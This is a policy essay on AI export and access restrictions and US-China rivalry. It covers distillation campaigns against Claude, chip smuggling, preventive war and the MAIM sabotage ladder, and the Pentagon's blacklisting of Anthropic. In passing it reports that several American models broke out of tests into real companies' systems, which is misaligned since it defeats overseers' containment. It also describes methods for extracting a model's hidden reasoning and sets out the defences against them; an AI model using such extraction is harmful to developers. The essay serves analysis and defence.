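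People disagree about how much of this Chinese companies do in secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had high confidence in these attributions, which it based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen, but no court has tested them.

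In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader accusations in a joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies, described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

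Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese users go through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests to disguise it. The House Select Committee on China described this market in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. One wholesaler supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of usage a day. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, top listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 sales.

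Many of those buyers presumably just wanted to use Claude and would have had little need for a reseller if Anthropic had sold to them directly. But a Chinese AI developer that wanted to train a competing model on answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would probably have to hide this even if it could open an account legally, because both companies restrict it.

Estimates of how much distillation has helped China vary widely. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to the company's own training improvements. Anthropic's figures partly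 support the sceptics, because DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies but still built some of China's best models.

### Chips, staff and break-ins

Smugglers usually buy restricted chips through a front company and ship them to China via a country such as Malaysia or Thailand. Lohn estimates that the smuggled chips are worth billions of dollars in total. The House committee collected most of the cases below, and some are much better proven than others.

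| Case | Scale | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Former Google engineer | More than 1,000 files on Google's AI computing systems | Convicted in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips exported or nearly exported | One guilty plea and two people charged, December 2025 |
| Co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates | $2.5 billion of servers | Indicted in March 2026 |
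| Three people using Thai front companies | 750 servers worth $170 million, ordered but not obtained | Charged in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek's use of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips | Several thousand chips, according to press reports | Alleged by an American official |
| Distillation by MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek | More than 16 million exchanges | Alleged by Anthropic |

The largest alleged smuggling case has not been proven, and the guilty plea concerns a much smaller sum. Chinese companies can also legally use chips in other countries over the internet, because export rules restrict where chips go but not who uses them remotely. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

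Denial is clearly a cause of chip smuggling. In the Gatekeeper case, warehouse workers put a fake brand on Nvidia chips and declared them as "adapters", which would have been pointless if the buyer could have ordered them openly. Some were H200s, a model that the Commerce Department began to consider licensing for China a month after the case became public. It is less clear that legal sales would end the smuggling. Beijing reportedly approved some H200 purchases in January, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Smugglers could also still sell the more powerful Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

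Recruitment is mostly legal. China has offered researchers generous terms through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, though Lohn says it has also used coercion. Nobody has published a good count of how many AI specialists it has gained this way. Lohn attributes some of the loss to American policies that put off foreign researchers. The June order, which briefly shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of models they had built, probably added to the problem. Recruitment can also turn into theft, as with the Google engineer, who was secretly chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up while still employed at Google.

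Breaking in to steal a model's weights could give a rival the most, but this route has the least public evidence. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of the company's designs, but does not link the breach to China. No public case shows a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a careful theft and has little reason to announce one.

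### Would it happen anyway?

Chinese spying on American technology is much older than any restriction on AI models. Lohn traces it back to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago. He also cites Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. Prosecutors charged the Google engineer in 2024, two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos.

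China also blocks American AI services with its internet filters. Lohn thinks its leaders fear depending on technology that a foreign government could cut off or a foreign developer could tamper with. This weakens the idea that China steals only because the United States refuses to sell. But Chinese companies do not always want what the state wants. An engineer at Moonshot AI, for example, may pay a reseller for Claude even if censors want to keep it out of the country.

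Selling a model openly makes distillation easier. According to the American agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only a few weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so if the agencies are right, copying can be very fast. Moonshot AI could get access to Fable 5 despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers because the model was on sale to nearly everyone else.

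Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, is a harder case for both sides. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The American agencies say Zhipu had copied billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. If these reports are right, withholding Mythos did not protect its abilities for long, but Zhipu also did not need to steal Mythos to match it. The case also counts against the hope that safeguards on a model's answers keep hacking skills from passing to its copies.

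Denying rivals access to AI probably changes how they try to take it more than how much they try to take. If a company withholds a model, the general public can't distill it by training other models on its answers, and a rival that badly wants it then has more reason to break in or bribe an employee. Such attempts would be rarer than distillation because they are difficult and risky, but one success would do more damage than millions of questions asked to distill a model.

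Data over time could test whether denial causes theft. If it does, attempts should rise soon after a restriction, focus on restricted models rather than equally good models that are on sale, and fall when access returns. If rivals would steal anyway, attempts should rise and fall with the technology's value, and lifting a ban should make little difference.

The events of 2026 would make a good test, since Anthropic withheld one model in April and the government closed and reopened access to two others in June. But nobody has published counts of attempted break-ins at AI companies before and after those dates. Google reported that distillation attempts had increased over the year to February 2026, but there was more to copy by then, and developers may have become better at noticing the attempts.

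One detail of MiniMax's campaign favours the second explanation. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic barred Chinese companies from both models, so the target had become more valuable but the ban had not changed. On the other side, officials reportedly suspected in June that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. That would fit Lohn's prediction, but it comes from a single unconfirmed report.

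### How theft and control feed each other

Each theft gives officials a reason to tighten control. Tighter control means fewer people can buy the technology, which makes it worth more to thieves and encourages the next theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes much of this cycle for chips. As Washington tightened its rules, Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled, set up front companies and rented computers abroad, and each workaround "required a new response". On this view, distillation is the latest workaround, because it lets a company with too few chips benefit from computing that another company has done.

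Anthropic and the House committee have both called for new controls. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chips, since copying a model on a large scale also takes computing power. It cited distillation again in July when it called for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The House committee proposed requiring licences for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips through the cloud, and in November Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips.

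China can retaliate. After the American agencies published their accusations, it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). According to Just Security, China's most powerful option is to restrict exports of critical minerals, which it has done before.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that tighter control leads in turn to more theft. This clearly holds for chips and resold accounts, but it is still a prediction for model weights. Anthropic, one of the advocates of control, says that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that export controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on copying. That may be true, but if slow progress shows that controls work and fast progress shows that they need tightening, it is hard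 to see what would count as evidence against them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, although that does not make its evidence false.

### Is distillation theft?

American politicians regularly call distillation theft, but US law does not clearly treat it that way. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, goes through the possibilities:

- **Copyright** protects a model's code, which distillation does not copy. It does not protect answers that an AI wrote without enough human authorship.
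- **Patents** cover particular inventions, and training on a model's answers does not by itself use one.
- **Trade secrets** must be secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, the main federal law against hacking, is the most promising. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, so breaking a website's terms of use is generally not enough. Using false accounts to get back in after a company has banned you might be.

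The strongest legal case is therefore against the fraud that surrounds distillation rather than the training itself. Lohn was unsure whether any existing law prohibits distillation, and the House committee admitted that it used "steal" to include conduct that existing law does not always cover. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing definite.

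The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions over distillation, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April. Lohn doubted that it was strong enough to deter model theft. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and models derived from them, and a separate bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, neither was law by mid-October, and the government had not yet put any company on its export blacklist for distillation. Zhipu was already on that list, but for helping to modernise China's military.

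### Better security instead of narrower access

A developer can also make its models harder to copy while continuing to sell them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. With some newer models, recently created accounts can no longer edit the conversation history, which had been a way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts and, according to Anthropic, wrongly stops fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and charges for blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost money.

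According to 许, these measures meant Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue from distillers, who had been paying customers, and some developers had to update their software. But they target copying and leave most foreign users alone, which fits the threat far better than the June order did. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent, which would interrupt the cycle of theft and control.

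It is too early to know how long the improvement will last. The figures are Anthropic's own, and a company can measure only the distillation it detects. Distillers may also move to models with weaker protection, which is why Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defences. Martindale notes that Chinese companies can buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to stop than a direct attack.

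Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rivals will get around any single control, and recommends combining limits on chips with checks on who uses frontier models and how. Rivals would find it harder to evade several controls at once, but some of the checks would also restrict access. They would be more heavy-handed if officials aimed them at whole nationalities rather than at suspicious use.

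Protecting the weights is harder. The Cipher Brief cites experts who think ordinary commercial security cannot keep a determined state out of an internet-connected system. Lohn wants mandatory security standards for AI companies large enough to afford them, perhaps those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. He also thinks Congress should demand assurances of good security before it helps developers with energy, water, finance or lighter regulation.

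Restricting customers would not remove the need for any of this. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the weights were still on servers that somebody might break into, and some employees still had access to them. Having fewer users and cloud providers may give an intruder fewer ways in, but the company has to guard the weights however many customers it serves.

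## Could denial lead to sabotage or war?

Stealing a model leaves the owner with the original, so a rival that fears what the owner will do with its lead may prefer to damage the model or stop the owner from building the next one. Preventive force (sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage) is much graver than theft, but some writers think exclusive access to AI could provoke it.

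Leicht argued in March 2025 that if security agencies control frontier AI, fewer countries can use it, and a country that expects to fall far behind might fight before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Leicht noted that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had warned of the same instability in *Genesis*, his 2024 book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Leicht also wondered whether the danger would be as great if governments regarded AI as a civilian achievement.

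Countries often fall behind their rivals, and they nearly always find a less damaging response than starting a war. The argument that denial could lead to war therefore needs a reason why this case might be different.

### Why a stronger state's promise is worth little

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can foresee its result should both prefer a bargain that avoids it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fail to reach one. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have good reason to bluff. War can also break out between governments that understand each other perfectly, because one of them cannot bind itself to keep the bargain.

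A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented an attack today. But no court can enforce that promise, and the state will want to demand more once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, its declining rival foresees this and attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion.

Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push hard anyway, so there was little point in making the promise.

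*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why most rising states are not attacked. A rising state can usually satisfy a worried rival with concessions, since both gain from avoiding war, and slow growth leaves time for many small bargains. Concessions fail only when power shifts so far and so fast that the rival would lose more by waiting than the rising state can credibly offer.

Some people expect AI to produce this kind of sudden shift. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and gives a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that develops it alone will gain a decisive advantage over all others. Other countries would then be unable to punish it for breaking a treaty. They might gladly accept a share of the wealth that superintelligence created, but they could not ensure that they received it.

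### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what drives the result. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of states.

Suppose a leader and a denied state compete for a prize worth 1 a year, and both value each year at 0.9 times the year before. The whole future stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would permanently settle who owns the prize, but fighting it would reduce the denied state's payoff by 1. The denied state has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a one in ten chance next year, when the leader's AI will have matured.

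If the denied state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a later war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so from next year the leader can keep the entire prize without provoking a fight. Even if the leader hands over all of this year's prize, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the denied state, so it does better by attacking.

If the leader shares enough of its technology to keep the denied state's later chance of winning at some higher level, *q*, the later fallback becomes 10*q* − 1. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1), which exceeds 4 once *q* is above about 0.43.

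| Situation | War now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice for the denied state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, later chance 0.1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| Some sharing, later chance 0.3 | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| More sharing, later chance 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| No sharing, but war costs 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

In this example, a little sharing is not enough to make the denied state prefer peace, because it still expects to lose most of its bargaining power. The cost of war matters at least as much as sharing. If that cost rises above 4, the denied state prefers peace even when the leader shares nothing.

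The calculation assumes that the leader will later concede only what the denied state could win by fighting. Powell's method also allows for a more generous leader, which promises everything except what it could secure for itself by war. If war also costs the leader 1, it could secure 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 next year, leaving 2 to promise. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the denied state, still less than 4. But much less sharing would keep the peace with such a leader, because the threshold for *q* falls from 0.43 to about 0.23.

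### What the example leaves out

Permission to use a model does not solve the problem if the leader can withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's order, so a rival would be unwise to rely on such access for its security. Fearon suggests a more reliable remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. The nearest equivalents in AI are chips, model weights or a share in a joint project, which security officials least want to hand over.

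The example also assumes that the effects of war are permanent. Bombing a data centre would delay its owner, but the engineers would still know how to build another model. If the delay is only a year or two, the attack is worth much less than 4, unless the attacker expects to use the time to take the lead itself.

Both sides in the example know the odds, but nobody knows how much military power a given AI model will provide. The example also assumes an enormous fall, from 0.5 to 0.1. A Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at hacking within about five months, and a lag that short would hardly ruin China's chances in a war. The example becomes relevant to AI if a lead starts to compound, for instance because the leader's AI does most of the work of building its successor.

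Powell also argues that, even without a sudden shift in power, a state may attack because arming itself indefinitely against a threat would cost more than trying to remove it. A long, expensive AI race could create that temptation even if neither side pulled ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under mutual assured destruction in the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They propose an equivalent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state dares to seek AI dominance because its rivals would disable the project. In the worked example, the denied state's later chances would then never collapse, because the leader would expect a bid for dominance to fail.

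They set out a ladder of possible responses, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
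| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this standoff already exists because large AI projects are hard to protect. Missiles can destroy data centres above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. But the standoff has to be maintained, so they want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

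MAIM concerns attempts to dominate, and refusing to sell a chatbot abroad is not in itself such an attempt. But when a government withdraws its best models from foreign users and keeps the next ones secret, rivals find it harder to tell whether it is only restricting access or also seeking dominance.

A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms run inside. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses a paper by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that shows why this matters. If a state can see its rival arming, the threat of attack may be enough to stop the rival. But a state that cannot see clearly may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

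Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI developers is easy, and that at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it obeys the rules. The first reply conflicts with calls for AI companies to protect their weights better, because that protection would also blind a rival that relies on spying for reassurance. Better information also does not always calm people. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims.

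Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI takes over AI research entirely. Even a tenfold speed-up would squeeze a decade of progress into a year. But a rival might not be able to tell when AI stops helping researchers and starts replacing them. A rival that attacks early will look like an unprovoked aggressor, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a vague limit still deters, since a leader unsure where the limit lies has to be careful. That works only if the leader and its rivals roughly agree on where the danger starts.

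In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller thinks that small attacks are harder to prevent than large ones because they look cheaper and easier to hide, and that a small conflict can escalate into a large one. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it would willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to ruin the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, such as an attack on targets outside the AI industry.

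Hendrycks and colleagues expect hacking to make missile strikes unnecessary. They note that the result of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no faults, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But secrecy weakens the deterrent, which depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to act. A company that blames a ruined training run on faulty software learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Covert sabotage may therefore delay a project without doing much to discourage the next one.

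*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticises MAIM, rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, arguing that the United States should be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. An AI industry that can survive an attack is a less tempting target, although a rival may find its resilience alarming for the reasons MAIM's supporters give.

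### Oil and Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known case of a state going to war after others cut off its supplies. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch took similar steps. By August, American oil had stopped flowing. The Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders saw that every month of waiting weakened them. In December, Japan attacked the American fleet and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

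Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends on imports has a strong reason to avoid war while it trusts its suppliers, but if it comes to believe they will cut it off, its dependence becomes a reason to fight before it declines. Japan in 1941 fits this theory closely. It also fits Fearon's model, because Japan's shrinking oil reserve made its loss of power large and quick.

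Other historians and political scientists put more weight on Japan's own politics. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) blames a system in which the army and navy each backed the other's plans for expansion, until the country had taken on far more than it could manage. The embargo was also a response to Japanese conquest. Japan could probably have restored its oil imports by giving up much of the territory it had taken, but its leaders refused. On this reading, the embargo had more effect on when Japan attacked the United States than on whether the two countries would clash.

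The readings are compatible. An embargo is most dangerous when the target is already aggressive and sees the terms for lifting it as humiliating, and Japan met both conditions. Mueller likewise cites Japan as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in AI.

American officials also appear to have applied the freeze more harshly than Roosevelt first intended. According to Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007), Roosevelt had not ordered a complete oil embargo, but officials led by Dean Acheson refused to release the dollars Japan needed to pay for oil. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt knew and whether he minded. Either way, a freeze that allowed some trade in principle became a total ban in practice, much as an order about foreign nationals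 later shut down Fable 5 for everyone.

One important weakness in the comparison with AI is that Japan had no other large supplier of the oil its ships needed, while a country that loses access to an American model can usually find another that is slightly worse. Chips are a closer match, because Chinese developers need them and struggle to replace them. Yet China answered four years of chip controls with costly measures well short of war: smuggling, stockpiling, limits on mineral exports and investment in its own industry.

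### Osirak and what bombing achieves

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had built near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack took minutes and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. People who favour preventive strikes often cite the raid as a success.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the raid in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had no firm weapons programme until after the attack, when Saddam Hussein's government began one in secret. Iraq had to take a slower, more difficult technical route and wasted a great deal of effort, but ten years later it was about to be able to build a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

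The raid on Osirak arguably bought time, and nobody knows what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. But it also convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed a bomb and should hide their work. Inspectors, who could visit Osirak, knew much less about the programme that replaced it. An attack on an AI project could easily have the same effect. The engineers and their methods would survive, the government would probably take over from the company, and the next data centre would be better hidden and defended.

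Israel also chose a target that could not retaliate effectively. China and the United States could each do terrible damage to the other after losing a data centre, so the comparatively mild consequences of the 1981 raid are little guide to what would follow such an attack.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, almost all of them at one company, TSMC. China claims the island as its territory. American controls stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, and analysts disagree about whether this makes war more likely.

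The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that denying China chips weakens its reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies buy their best chips from Taiwan, a war that wrecked the island's chip plants would hurt China too. If they were cut off, China would lose less from such a war, while the United States would still stand to lose most of its supply. If AI then decides the balance of power, destroying the plants could look attractive to China. In the worked example, this corresponds to reducing what the denied state would lose from war.

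Supporters of the controls reply that the restrictions leave China's armed forces with less computing power, and so a poorer chance of winning a war. They also point out that capturing Taiwan's chip plants would be of little use. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant cooperation with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. And China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there.

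Liu's point is persuasive about seizing the plants but does not apply to destroying them. Thompson's argument is therefore sound, but it covers only one of the consequences China would face. A war over Taiwan could also bring in the United States, close China's main shipping routes and risk nuclear escalation, so the loss of some chip supplies is unlikely to decide whether China goes to war. The controls probably raise the risk of war slightly through one channel and lower it through another, and nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

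Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home to depend less on Taiwan. That would reduce what China could gain by destroying Taiwan's chip plants, although it might also weaken one American reason for defending the island. AI facilities could come under attack even in a war unrelated to AI. Mueller notes that either side in a war over Taiwan might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to give way.

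### Why a nuclear power might be able to wait

Thirty years after publishing the model of preventive war, Fearon doubts that AI will shift the balance of power between nuclear states enough to cause such a war. In a chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. A major power could have overrun it in an earlier age, but its nuclear weapons now make an invasion far too dangerous, however much richer or better armed its enemies become.

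To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps going right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. It could get around a near-perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country or sending them by sea. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to bring the sudden military advantage that would justify panic, and is more worried about terrorists with biological weapons.

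If this is right, the numbers in the worked example are wrong for China and the United States. The denied state's later prospects would not collapse, and war would cost far more than 4. A country without nuclear weapons has more to fear from a leader's AI, but few such countries could destroy American or Chinese data centres. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar view about conventional war, arguing that armies adapt to new weapons and that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily.

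China might also not want to interfere. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their work and then put the technology to better use. It would then have good reason to spy on the research but not to attack it, since an attack would disrupt the work it hoped to copy.

The sceptics are convincing about what AI can do, but leaders decide whether to go to war based on what they believe it can do. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, and admits that companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate it. Governments can make the same mistake when they restrict access. An official who calls a commercial model too dangerous for foreigners to use is also telling rivals that it is militarily important, and those rivals can no longer test it themselves.

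### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI for several years. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and officials from both held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under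 human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these. In 2026, several American models broke out of tests and entered the systems of real companies. If one had entered a Chinese power company's systems, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for sabotage. A quick explanation through an agreed channel could have prevented a dangerous response.

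A channel of this kind helps with misunderstandings, but it cannot make a stronger state keep its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests training a superintelligent AI to refuse if its own government asks it to overpower other countries. Other countries would have to check that the training had worked and that nobody had later reversed it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could give rivals a reason to cooperate in limiting the spread of AI.

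China and the United States already share those dangers, and they could cooperate against terrorists without either trusting the other with a decisive lead. But the agreements announced so far do not let either government inspect the other's data centres, and Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

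## Can a government take frontier AI from its own companies by force?

A government that treats a model as a strategic asset may want to use it in ways its developer forbids. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions. When the company refused, the Pentagon blacklisted it instead. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal.

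### The two uses Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms let the Pentagon use them for intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2025, with those limits in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

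That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. An agency may lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person that no analyst has time to piece together, but a model could piece them together cheaply for millions of people.

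On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused to supply Claude without the restrictions, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

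The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

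The formal justification came three days after the announcement, in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He called Anthropic a hostile party that posed an unacceptable risk. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk in slightly different words, and each led to a separate case.

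| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Who heard the challenge | Judge Lin in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law Congress wrote to stop hostile outsiders from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic had shown that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government stopped disputing this and argued instead that the company might poison a later version. Lin did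 not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more deference. In April it refused to suspend the supply chain risk label, contrasting one company's "relatively contained" financial risk with judges managing military technology during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In its final opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform.

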